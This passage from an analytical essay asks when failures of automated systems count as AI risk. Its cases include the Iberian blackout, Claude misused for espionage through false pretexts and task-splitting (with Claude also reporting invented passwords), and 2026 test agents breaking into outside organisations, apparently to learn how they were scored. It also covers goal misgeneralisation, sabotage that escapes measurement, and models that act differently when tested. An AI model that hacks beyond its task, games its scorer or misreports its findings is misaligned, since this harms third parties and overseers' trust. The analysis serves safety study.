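El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025* reports that, during the judge's investigation of the blackout, the armed forces' cyber command visited five control centres, a civilian cybersecurity office made twelve visits, and the national cybersecurity institute sent eight reports. Police also went through 8,028 recordings and 1,296 emails from Red Eléctrica and found no mention of an intrusion. Orain's *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026) reported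 in January that Judge Calama had closed the case because there were not even minimal signs of terrorist sabotage.

How much does it prove that nobody found anything? That depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there had been an attack. Let $p$ be the probability of an attack before the search and $d$ the chance that the search would detect one. If it finds nothing, and never raises a false alarm, the probability falls to

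$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

If the initial probability of an attack is 10 per cent, a search that detects nine attacks in ten and finds nothing lowers it to about 1.1 per cent. A search that detects only half of attacks lowers it to about 5.3 per cent. These figures are invented, but Stuxnet is a reason to worry that the detection rate $d$ could be low, because skilled attackers may leave little to find.

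The Spanish finding rests on more than the search, because investigators could also explain the blackout without an attacker. One of the ten thermal power stations scheduled to steady the voltage became unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica did not replace it for the middle of the day. At 12:03 an unusual oscillation began. The committee traced it to one installation, and heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* attributes it to a faulty inverter control. An inverter turns direct current, such as that from solar panels, into the grid's alternating current. The operator's countermeasures calmed the oscillation but raised the voltage, and several power stations did less to hold it down than the rules required. At 12:32 plants began to disconnect themselves, some improperly, and each loss pushed the voltage higher for the rest.

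An attacker might tamper with a device like the inverter, but that alone would not have caused the blackout. The attacker would also have needed a power station to drop out the night before, the operator not to replace it, and plants with different owners to fall short on voltage control at the same time. When the interim report came out, the chairman of ENTSO-E, the European grid operators' association, said that nothing pointed to a cyberattack (Insurance Journal, 2025). ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, which summarises the final report of March 2026 by a panel of 49 experts, lists oscillations, poor voltage control and cascading disconnections among many interacting factors.

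Calama thought the remaining dispute was a matter for administrative or civil law. In April 2026 the Spanish energy regulator opened proceedings that may lead to penalties (CNMC, 2026).

The blackout is an awkward case for the broad sense of AI risk. Automatic protection disconnected plants too early, which looks like harm from a decision handed to a machine. But heise online also reports that people were manually switching the equipment that absorbs excess voltage, far too slowly, and that the experts want this switching automated.

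### When the attacker uses an AI system

In the attack on Kyiv, a program did the switching, but people had decided in advance what it would do. An attacker who uses an AI system can also leave some of those decisions to the system.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It reports that the group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

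The group's operators chose the targets. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and their software broke the operation into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Several copies of the model then explored the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and sorted stolen data by its value. People approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and its human supervisor for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

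This account calls for caution because the attribution to a Chinese group and the figure of 80 to 90 per cent both rest on Anthropic's word. Anthropic names no victim and publishes none of the technical traces that would let other investigators look for the same intruders, and outside security researchers complained about this when the report appeared. The company saw only what happened on its own systems. It also sells Claude for cyber defence, a use the report recommends. The account may still be true, and a company has little to gain from admitting that spies misused its product for some time before it noticed.

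The figure also makes the model sound more independent than the account describes. A model that performs nine steps in ten has done most of the work, but the operators chose the victims and could stop the operation at each important stage. According to the report, Claude's errors were an obstacle to greater independence. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

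If the account is broadly right, the campaign is AI risk in the middle sense, which includes misuse. In *Mapping out AI Functions in Intelligent Disaster (Mis)Management and AI-Caused Disasters*, Pouresmaeil, Afroogh and Jiao (2025) class cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as partly human-caused and partly technological, with no AI category. They add that such classifications depend on context. An attack carried out mostly by a trained model seems a clear reason to add an AI category.

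As far as the account shows, this case is not AI risk in the narrow sense, which requires a model to pursue an aim its maker did not intend. The model was testing a client's defences, which is work that Anthropic wants Claude to do. Anthropic did not intend it to spy for anyone, but the spying was a consequence of its work, not its aim. Similarly, a courier who carries a bomb in the belief that it is a parcel aims only to deliver a parcel. The harmful aim belonged to the operators, who got roughly what they wanted. The passwords the model invented don't change this, because they hindered the operators without serving any other purpose that Anthropic could identify. The cases in 2026 in which AI agents broke into outside systems during tests need a different analysis, because no such operators were behind them.

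### Code that its author no longer wants

The intention criterion works best while the code's author still wants the harm. But code can keep running after its author has changed his mind, and it can reach machines he never meant to affect.

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that was meant to spread quietly across the early internet. He had misjudged how fast it would copy itself, and it brought computers across the United States to a halt. Morris and a friend tried to send out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. An appeals court later upheld his conviction, ruling that the law required intent only for the unauthorised access, not for the damage.

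Stuxnet spread to many computers far outside Natanz. One explanation was that a programming error had let it escape. Langner found this implausible and suspected that somebody was shifting the blame for an unanticipated side effect of the design. On either account, the developers meant to break centrifuges at one plant and did not intend the wider spread.

Whether the original intention still determines the classification depends on the harm. Suppose a government releases a worm to disable an enemy's railways, signs a peace treaty a month later and finds that it cannot stop the worm. Any disruption after the treaty is still harm from malicious code, because the worm is doing what its makers built it to do, even if they now regret it. Similarly, a landmine that kills a farmer after a war is still a weapon that somebody laid. The makers' failure to include a way to stop the worm is a design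 fault and a second cause of the harm.

If the worm also stops trains in a neutral country, the original intention matters much less in classifying the harm. Nobody wanted those trains to stop. The harm came from a mistake about where the program would spread, and an accurate record would call it a fault in a malicious program. The network clogged by Morris's worm is a similar case. His intention to enter other people's computers made him guilty, but it does not explain the damage.

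Neither kind of unwanted harm is AI risk in the narrow sense if the worm follows fixed instructions, because a change in its creators' wishes cannot give the program a new aim. The answer is less clear for a worm that uses a trained model to choose its own methods, a possibility that Turchin and Denkenberger raise for future viruses in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. The creators' original intention would still explain why such a worm attacked railways, but not why it found new ways to keep them from switching it off, unless they had asked for that too.

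## Goal-directed behaviour and how to test for it

People explain nearly everything in terms of aims, including cars that won't start, and mostly don't mean it literally. They would probably say the same of a computer worm that found its own ways to keep running. AI risk in the narrow sense requires that a system literally has an aim and that its makers did not intend that aim. A system can meet the first condition without the second. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several tests for whether a system has an aim, which often give different results for the same machine.

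### Aims as predictions

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what an object will do. From the physical stance, an observer calculates from the object's materials and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes the object will work as its designer intended, the way people expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the object as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act to get what it wants. Dennett counts a system as having beliefs and aims if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail.

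A chess computer passes the test because its owner cannot calculate its next move from the circuits, but can make a good guess by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move. A lectern fails because anyone can predict that it will stay where it is without assuming that it wants to.

One objection is that the answer seems to depend on who is predicting. An engineer with the chess program's code and enough time could work out its moves by hand without assuming anything about winning. Dennett replied to objections of this kind that such a person would still miss a real pattern. For instance, many chess programs with quite different code make the same move because it is the winning one. This reply is much weaker for a thermostat, because saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees adds no predictions to saying that it switches on below 20 degrees.

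Another objection is that behaviour can fit an aim by luck. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stop the water. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this example against a mathematical version of Dennett's idea, in which a system is an agent if assuming an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. The paper adds that this version cannot work for a system with very few possible behaviours, because the description of its behaviour is already as short as it can be. This is a serious weakness for judging warning systems, whose output may be little more than an alarm or no alarm.

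### Changing the consequences

Kenton and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, propose a different test. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A policy is the rule that links what a system observes to what it does. A profit-maximising firm, for example, would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

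Their smallest example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can step left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability $p=0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q=0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse steps right, it gets the cheese either by going where it meant to and finding it there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

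$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)=0.675+0.025=0.70$$

Stepping left gives the mouse the other 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese steps right. In general, the advantage of stepping right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$, which is 0.40 here.

Now suppose that experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips three times in four, which makes $p=0.25$ and the advantage $-0.40$. After enough trials to learn this, a mouse that wants the cheese will step left in order to slide right. A clockwork mouse that always steps right behaved identically to the real one before the change, but its success now falls from 70 per cent to 30.

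The same method can show whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes the right-hand square. If the experimenters hand out cheese by lottery wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants only cheese should stop responding to changes in the ice, because where it goes no longer affects whether it gets cheese. A mouse that likes the right-hand square will go on responding.

A thermostat by itself fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on and make the room colder. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, the same way. The training process adapts to changed consequences, but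 the finished policy usually doesn't, because nobody is updating it any longer.

It is less clear how the test applies to an agent built on a language model. Its learned parameters are also fixed after training. However, Kenton and colleagues say that humans are easy to classify partly because one can tell them that the consequences of their actions have changed, and one can tell a language model too. If the agent adapts sensibly to many such changes, it is closer to the mouse than to the thermostat. A sceptic could answer that it still follows a fixed rule from text to action, though a far more complicated one than the thermostat's.

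Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the investigator includes. If a model of the mouse leaves out the cheese, being on the right will look like the mouse's aim. The test also requires someone to change the consequences and observe what happens, which is easy for software in a simulation but impossible for a Soviet computer of 1983. A capable system might also behave differently because someone is testing it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) warns that a learned optimiser (a trained system that itself pursues an objective) may conceal an objective that differs from the one in training.

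### Competence in pursuit of the wrong aim

A system that adapts to the consequences of its actions has an aim, though not necessarily one that anyone intended. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, studied how a trained system can end up with the wrong aim even when its makers rewarded the right behaviour throughout training.

In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated landscape earns rewards for visiting coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know at the start. During training it has a partner that knows the order, and it learns to follow the partner. When the researchers then turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner around all the obstacles and lost points at every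 wrong sphere, although it could observe the losses.

The agent lost its competence with the inverted view, but with the bad partner it kept its competence and used it for the wrong aim. Shah, Varma and colleagues call this second failure goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, it occurs when a system in a new situation is still capable of what the intended goal requires, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. They count a system as capable of a task if people could quickly tune it to do the task well, and they call this definition provisional.

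The difference affects how much harm a failure does. An agent that stood still or wandered at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, whereas the one that followed the bad partner ended up well below zero. The difference also affects which repair will work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions and rating them. Better predictions would help if the system had been failing through incompetence, but they could make things worse if its ratings were wrong, because it would plan more effectively for the wrong result. More varied training may help when the ratings are wrong. In another experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues, agents trained on short games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone, while agents trained on longer games learned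 to stop.

Under this criterion, several goals can fit the same behaviour, and the word "goal" can come to mean very little. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown letters each, in which it asked for the missing values before answering. When they then asked it for 6 plus 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe its misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Most people would call that a habit. Their definition counts it as a goal because it doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally or to "desire" anything, but an investigator who applies the definition to an accident will need better evidence than behaviour that fits a goal. One could forbid direct questions and see whether the model finds another way to get the user to supply a number, since a habit would probably break down.

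### Misalignment and mistakes

A later paper from the same company, by then called Google DeepMind, draws the line differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it misalignment when an AI system "knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". It calls it a mistake when the system causes harm directly, through a short series of outputs, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend. In the paper's example, an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because the agent does not know that the line needs maintenance.

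They draw the line there because the two call for different precautions. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to work about as well against AI mistakes as it does against human ones, so they mostly set mistakes aside. Against misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. They say many real cases will be mixtures of these categories. Their scheme also includes misuse by a person and "structural" harms, which arise from the interaction of many parties without any one being at fault.

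Much depends on the word "know", which Shah, Irpan and colleagues use very broadly. They include cases where a model has an "instinctive" bias that it picked up in training, and cases where it honestly believes that its developer is wrong and that a harmful action is good. This avoids disputes about consciousness, but it makes some cases hard to classify. The sphere-following agent, for example, could observe its falling score, but this made no difference to what it did. That could count either as knowing that it was doing badly and carrying on, or as not knowing.

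If the maintenance record was among the data the grid agent received, investigators could rerun the same afternoon with and without it. If the agent overloads the line in both cases, it probably never used the record, and the failure looks like a mistake. If the record changes the agent's behaviour, for instance if the agent then overloads the line and omits the overload from its report to the operators, it becomes hard to argue that the agent did not know about the maintenance.

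### Five systems

The last comparison is with two incidents from 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

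The table applies the four criteria to five systems, each in a case of actual or possible harm. The Aegis case is hypothetical because the crew of the Vincennes decided to fire.

| System and harm | Do aims predict its behaviour best? | Would other consequences change its behaviour? | Lost competence or wrong aim? | Misalignment or mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat next to a cold window overheats a room | Barely; its switching rule predicts as well | Not on its own; yes together with its designers | Lost competence | Mistake |
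| Soviet warning software reports sunlight as missiles, 1983 | No; the detector's design predicts better | No | Lost competence | Mistake |
| Aegis in automatic mode shoots at a friendly aircraft | Yes, for an outsider | Probably not on its own, because people wrote its rules for firing | Neither quite: intended aim, wrong identification | Mistake |
| Route planner sends cars down a flooded road | Yes | Yes, if someone updates its map | Neither: intended aim, missing data | Mistake |
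| AI agent under test enters an outside organisation's systems, 2026 | Yes | Probably; this needs reruns | Kept its competence; the aim is in dispute | Depends on whether it knew that the systems were outside the test |

Some of these entries are debatable. Shah, Irpan and colleagues defined "mistake" for advanced AI, so applying it to the thermostat's failure or the Soviet software stretches the term. The route planner's entry under changed consequences depends on counting a map update as informing the planner. That seems fair, since the mouse also has to learn about the ice.

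By every criterion, the Soviet software was not goal-directed. It would have reported the same five missiles whatever its report caused. The route planner is harder to classify because it does well on both tests for having an aim, yet nobody worries about route planners pursuing goals of their own.

### Whose aim it is

The route planner's makers gave it the goal of finding the fastest route, and it searches for that route. Its behaviour is goal-directed in much the same way as a homing missile's. If it sends cars down a flooded road, that is because it has no data about the flood. Goal-directed behaviour is therefore necessary for AI risk in the narrow sense, but far from sufficient.

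When the makers choose a system's aim, they record it in their documents and can use it to predict what the system will do in situations they never tested, though they may not think of every situation. If the system has an unintended aim, predictions based on the documents will be wrong. The makers of the sphere-following agent would have wrongly predicted that it would leave a bad partner as soon as it started losing points. They could also have watched it play thousands of games with good partners without noticing anything odd, because the intended and acquired aims led to the same moves in those games.

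Systems with a badly chosen aim fall between these. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes goal misspecification, in which the training objective fails to capture what people want, from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal even from a correct objective. In its example of misgeneralisation, an agent is rewarded for collecting a coin and for nothing else, but it learns to go to the end of the level because doing so nearly always coincided with collecting the coin in training. Both problems can occur in the same system.

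A badly specified aim may be one the makers did not intend, or one they did intend but specified incompletely. The grid program that learned to silence overload alarms by discarding the readings did what its written objective rewarded, but the engineers wanted fewer overloads. The makers of a route planner that sends heavy traffic past a school did want fast routes, but they forgot to account for a side effect. One way to tell such cases apart is to ask what the makers would say if they saw how the system got its result. The engineers would say that the program wasn't doing its job, while the planner's makers would say that it was doing its job with bad side effects. Plenty of real cases will fall between those answers.

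A design that looks safe can also produce an unintended aim. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal for a system that recommends news or videos. A system that maximises clicks may gain by nudging people towards extreme views, because such people are easier to predict. The proposal was to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks, on the reasoning that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on how the engineers obtain the model. If they build it from records of people's past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people will change the model, and through it the system's policy. By their test, the system may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although nobody wanted it to.

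### Consistent and inconsistent errors

All of this assumes that a failing AI system is pursuing something. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how often that is so. Their idea was to give a model the same task many times. A model with a stable wrong aim should go wrong in the same way each time, while a muddled one should go wrong in different ways. Statisticians call the consistent part of the error bias and the scattered part variance, and the study measures the scattered share:

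$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{error-incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

A value of 0 means that every error is consistent, and 1 means that all the error is scatter. For programming tasks, the researchers used automatic tests of the model's code. Suppose the code passes a particular test in a share $m$ of the runs, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The error is then $1-m$, the squared bias is $(1-m)^2$ and the variance is $m(1-m)$, which gives

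$$\text{error-incoherence}=\frac{m(1-m)}{1-m}=m.$$

For a single test, the measure is the pass rate. A test the model always fails scores 0, and one it fails in a tenth of the runs scores 0.9.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and several sizes of Qwen3. Each model got at least 30 attempts at each question. The questions came from two multiple-choice collections, one on science and one on general knowledge, and from a set about an AI's attitude to topics such as being switched off. The programming part used 500 real software problems. The researchers also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

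The clearest result was that errors became more scattered as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held across all the tasks and when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more scattered on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call this second trend noisy. In the surface-descending task, bias fell much faster than variance as models got larger, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there steadily. Averaging several answers reduced the scatter, as expected from theory, but an agent that acts in the world usually can't take back an action and average it with others.

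Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. In their summary of the work, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, many failures of AI in control rooms would look more like the accidents of the past forty years than like an AI carrying out its own plans.

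The paper drew much criticism. RobertM, in *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, objected that the abstract stressed the results in which larger models were less consistent, although in most experiments consistency stayed the same or improved with size. For one model family, Gemma3, scatter fell with size in four of five groups of questions. He also argued that a ratio is a poor guide to danger. A nearly perfect model could have tiny errors that were almost all scatter, and a broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly consistent. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The authors revised their text but stood by the finding on length and the claim that greater intelligence does not reliably make errors more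 consistent.

The reasoning-length result may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long chain can justify several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more, whoever was answering. Comparing attempts at the same question, as the researchers did, doesn't rule this out.

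The most important objection for a study of accidents is that the test cannot distinguish rare sabotage from rare mistakes. By the formula above, a model that works properly in nine runs and deliberately sabotages the tenth scores 0.9, the same as a model that makes a careless slip once in ten. The author who replied to RobertM argued that a scheming model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about some outcome that nobody wanted. That is true of a model that schemes every time, but RobertM was worried about one that looks friendly while people are measuring it, and the study cannot detect that.

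*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes a more constructive criticism, proposing reruns to separate the three. An agent may have read a safety instruction and lost track of it over a long task, failed to look for information it could have got by asking, or taken everything into account and acted harmfully anyway. Repeating the safety information just before the critical step should prevent the first failure, and giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more information should prevent the second. Harmful behaviour that persists after both changes is the most likely to reflect a wrong aim. Nobody seems to have tried this on the study's data, but it would suit accident investigators well because it can be applied to a single agent and a single incident.

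The study gives fairly good evidence that the errors of 2025 models were less consistent on longer tasks that have a right answer, but much weaker evidence about how likely later systems are to acquire unintended aims. Hägele and colleagues say that their tasks involved little or no reward misspecification, and that with badly chosen objectives they would worry about consistent errors coming to dominate as models improve. The incident at Hugging Face, in which the agents seemed to be aiming at the scoring, may be an example of this.

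### An opening and a reason to use it

A misconfigured test and a goal-directed agent can both be causes of a break-in, in the ordinary sense of "cause", if removing either one would have prevented it. If Anthropic's evaluations had kept the models away from outside systems, the models would not have breached any. But a thermostat in the same misconfigured test would not have breached any either. The misconfiguration let the agents reach the outside systems, and they used that access because they were pursuing some result.

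The aim may still have been one the testers intended. Testers of computer security skills tell a model to break into practice targets. If a set-up mistake replaces a practice target with a real company, a model that breaks in may be doing what its testers asked, but to a victim they didn't intend. This resembles Aegis shooting at a friendly aircraft. The phrase "misconfigured evaluations" suggests this reading of the Anthropic cases but does not establish it. By the standard of Shah, Irpan and colleagues, much would depend on whether the models had information showing that the organisations were real and continued anyway.

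By contrast, if METR is right about the OpenAI agents' motive, they were pursuing something outside the task, just as someone who breaks into an office to find out how an exam is marked is no longer taking the exam. The failure to contain the agents does not explain why they did this. Training that rewards high scores might explain it, in which case the aim came from a badly chosen objective.

Rerunning the test in a properly sealed copy could help decide between these explanations. Investigators could clearly mark the target as a real outside company, and an agent that had taken it for part of the exercise should then leave it alone. They could also give the agents the scoring rules at the start, so that agents that had wanted only the rules would no longer have a reason to break in. If the agents broke in anyway, investigators would have to look for another aim or consider whether the agents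 had simply learned to attack whatever they could reach.

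## Arguments for and against counting these failures as AI risk

Testing whether a system was pursuing an aim can show only whether its failure is AI risk in the narrow sense. A false missile warning or a stalled alarm program might still count in a wider sense, even if the system had no aim. Researchers who compile lists of AI risks disagree about where such failures belong.

### Where published taxonomies put them

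Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose action leads to the harm. For the narrow AI of the time (systems that handle one kind of task), their example of human error is an accident in critical infrastructure. A separate column in their table, for an AI system's own errors and bugs, is empty for existing narrow AI. For the more capable kind they expected soon, such as the brains of home robots and military drones, it lists self-improving ransomware. They attribute low-level technical errors to programmers or operators, and treat an AI system as an agent only once it has a model of itself and final goals. Their list covers only events that would end civilisation or kill everyone.

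They also treat a failure of nuclear deterrence systems as an AI catastrophe. They argue that nuclear forces are among the most automated weapons, because planners have made almost every decision in advance, and that computer mistakes have been a main cause of past near misses. This evidence concerns false alarms, such as the one Petrov dismissed, in which a detector misread sunlight. But the disaster they imagine is a strategic planning AI picking a dangerous way to "win" a nuclear war, such as a first strike or a doomsday weapon. Detection errors are little evidence of what such an AI would choose.

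*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by how they became dangerous. The cause can be human intent, human error, the system's environment, or changes the system made to itself. Each can occur before or after deployment, which gives eight pathways. Simple programming bugs count as human error, while bits flipped by cosmic rays or manufacturing defects count as environmental causes. The faulty chip that put 2s into NORAD's messages in 1980 would easily fit the environmental category if NORAD's computers were AI, but the taxonomy doesn't help decide whether they were.

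In *TASRA* (2023), Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell largely avoid the question of what counts as AI by covering harm to society from "AI or algorithms more broadly". They classify harms by accountability, using a decision tree meant to cover every case. If no single institution was primarily responsible for the technology, they attribute the harm to diffusion of responsibility. Otherwise, they ask whether the effects were bigger or worse than the creators expected, whether the creators were indifferent to them, or whether somebody used the technology as a weapon. They criticise Yampolskiy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention.

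Critch and Russell classify the Flash Crash of 2010 under diffusion of responsibility, because trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes. Scott and Yampolskiy label the same event both accidental and malicious. According to them, the programs were badly prepared for large volumes of trades that someone else had placed strategically.

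Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that sorting cases into accidents and misuse draws attention only to the last step before the harm. They add a structural perspective, which looks at the incentives and surroundings that make a harmful step likely, whoever takes it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, divide AI risk into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. They treat accidents as an "amplifier" that makes every kind of risk more likely and more severe, rather than as a main category. Their examples of local risks still include AI failures that disrupt a city's traffic management or black out a region.

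The largest collection of such lists is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and classified each by whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was expected, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Twenty-seven of the documents do not explicitly define the type of AI they discuss.

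*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only "emerging risks" from general-purpose AI, meaning risks at the frontier of what AI can do. This scope excludes every failure from before the 2020s, but it isn't an argument that those failures are not AI risks. The 2026 edition also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, to concentrate on the most uncertain questions, yet biased hiring software, for example, is still an AI risk.

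The stalled alarm program at FirstEnergy in 2003 shows how much the schemes differ. None of these researchers classified it, so the last column is an inference from their definitions.

| Taxonomy | Scope | Likely place of the alarm failure |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | AI systems that become dangerous | Mistake, if the program is AI |
| Turchin and Denkenberger | Global catastrophes from AI | Human error, but far too small to list |
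| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | "Sophisticated information processing" by machines | Accident, with structural causes |
| *TASRA* | Harm to society from AI or algorithms | Worse than expected, or diffusion of responsibility |
| Slattery and colleagues | Risks from published lists | Caused by AI, unexpected, after deployment, if the program is AI |
| Grey and Segerie | AI systems | Local risk or amplifier, if the program is AI |
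| Bengio and colleagues | General-purpose AI at the frontier | Outside the scope |

No scheme excludes the failure on the grounds that a coding error caused it. Whether a scheme counts it depends on how the compilers define AI and how large or new a harm has to be.

A classification scheme can also cover every case and still be useless. Critch and Russell give the example of sorting risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or points to helpful interventions. By that standard, the dispute over the old failures is about what people would learn or do differently if they counted those failures as AI risk.

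### The case for exclusion

The argument for leaving them out has two premises and a conclusion:

1. "AI risk" should refer to harms that depend on something distinctive of AI.
2. The historical failures depended on nothing distinctive of AI.
3. They therefore belong to system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with hazards in whole systems.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar distinction in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an AI hazard, in a passage quoted by Yampolskiy, as one in which the threat comes "primarily from the cognitive sophistication of the program" and not from the equipment it can use at the start. By this definition, a very capable program with only a screen might be an AI hazard because of what it could persuade people to do, while a simple program that controls a missile launcher would not be, because the danger comes from the launcher. Bostrom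 put failures of information infrastructure in another category, which covers systems that malfunction by accident or through a cyberattack and harm their users, third parties or a wider network. *Types of information hazards*, a list of his categories, has separate entries for the two. The FirstEnergy failure closely matches the infrastructure category.

But people often name a risk after its source, even when the harm is not distinctive. An electrical fire burns a house down just as any other fire does, but investigators still record that the wiring started it. By the same reasoning, a trained model's wrong identification is AI harm even if a tired clerk could have made the same mistake. Bostrom's definition also excludes cases its supporters may want to include, such as a small trained classifier that makes a ship fire on a friendly aircraft. The classifier isn't very sophisticated, and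 most of the danger comes from the missiles.

Supporters of exclusion could weaken their premise to require only that the harm depend on what a system learned from data. The classifier's mistake meets this requirement because it depends on training, but a blown fuse in the same computer does not. This weaker premise is reasonable, but it leads to something close to the middle sense of AI risk. Reserving the term for machines with unintended aims requires a further argument.

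The failures caused by the drifting clock at Dhahran, the broken chip at NORAD and the race condition in Ohio clearly did not depend on anything distinctive of AI. This is less clear for the Soviet satellites in 1983 and the Patriot batteries in 2003, which drew wrong conclusions from ambiguous evidence, as classifiers also do. A critic could say that drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence is what makes a system AI.

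In answer to this critic, if a person wrote the rule that sunlight satisfied, an engineer can read it and work out what else would satisfy it, which nobody can do with a classifier's learned numbers. This difference matters greatly to an engineer trying to prevent the next false alarm, but very little to an officer whose screen shows a missile. The premise therefore holds for these misidentifications only if learning from data is the distinctive feature.

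The conclusion assigns the failures to system safety, but that field overlaps with the study of AI risk. Khlaaf takes her definitions of hazard and failure from system safety and applies them to AI. One can reply that fields with shared methods can still have different subjects. Doctors and vets use many of the same antibiotics, but hospital statistics don't include sick animals. This reply shows that the two fields could keep separate records of failures, but people who build AI systems may still need the system safety record.

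### One name for different repairs

Another argument for exclusion is that a broad label obscures the different remedies these failures need. Slattery and colleagues warn that people use the same word for different problems. "Privacy" may mean that a model should not leak personal details from its training data, or that a government should not watch its citizens, and preventing the leak doesn't stop the surveillance. A broad definition of AI risk would cover problems at least as varied. FirstEnergy needed to correct a program and trim trees. A classifier that mislabels ships needs more varied training pictures or an independent sensor to check it. A system with an unintended aim needs a different objective and safeguards like those used against an untrustworthy employee. A minister who hears only that AI risk in the power grid has doubled can't tell which of these remedies to fund.

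Even the narrower word "accident" is ambiguous. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are accidents and that people do blame Boeing for them. Another commenter read the post as saying that a negligent disaster is not an accident. Under that usage, a list of accidents would leave out the cases with the most obvious remedy, which is to take more care.

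A broad label does not have to hide the differences between the things it covers, however. "Disease" covers both infections and cancer, but doctors don't treat tumours with antibiotics, because they also identify which disease the patient has. The repository's questions about who caused a risk, whether they expected it and when it occurs begin to separate AI risks in the same way.

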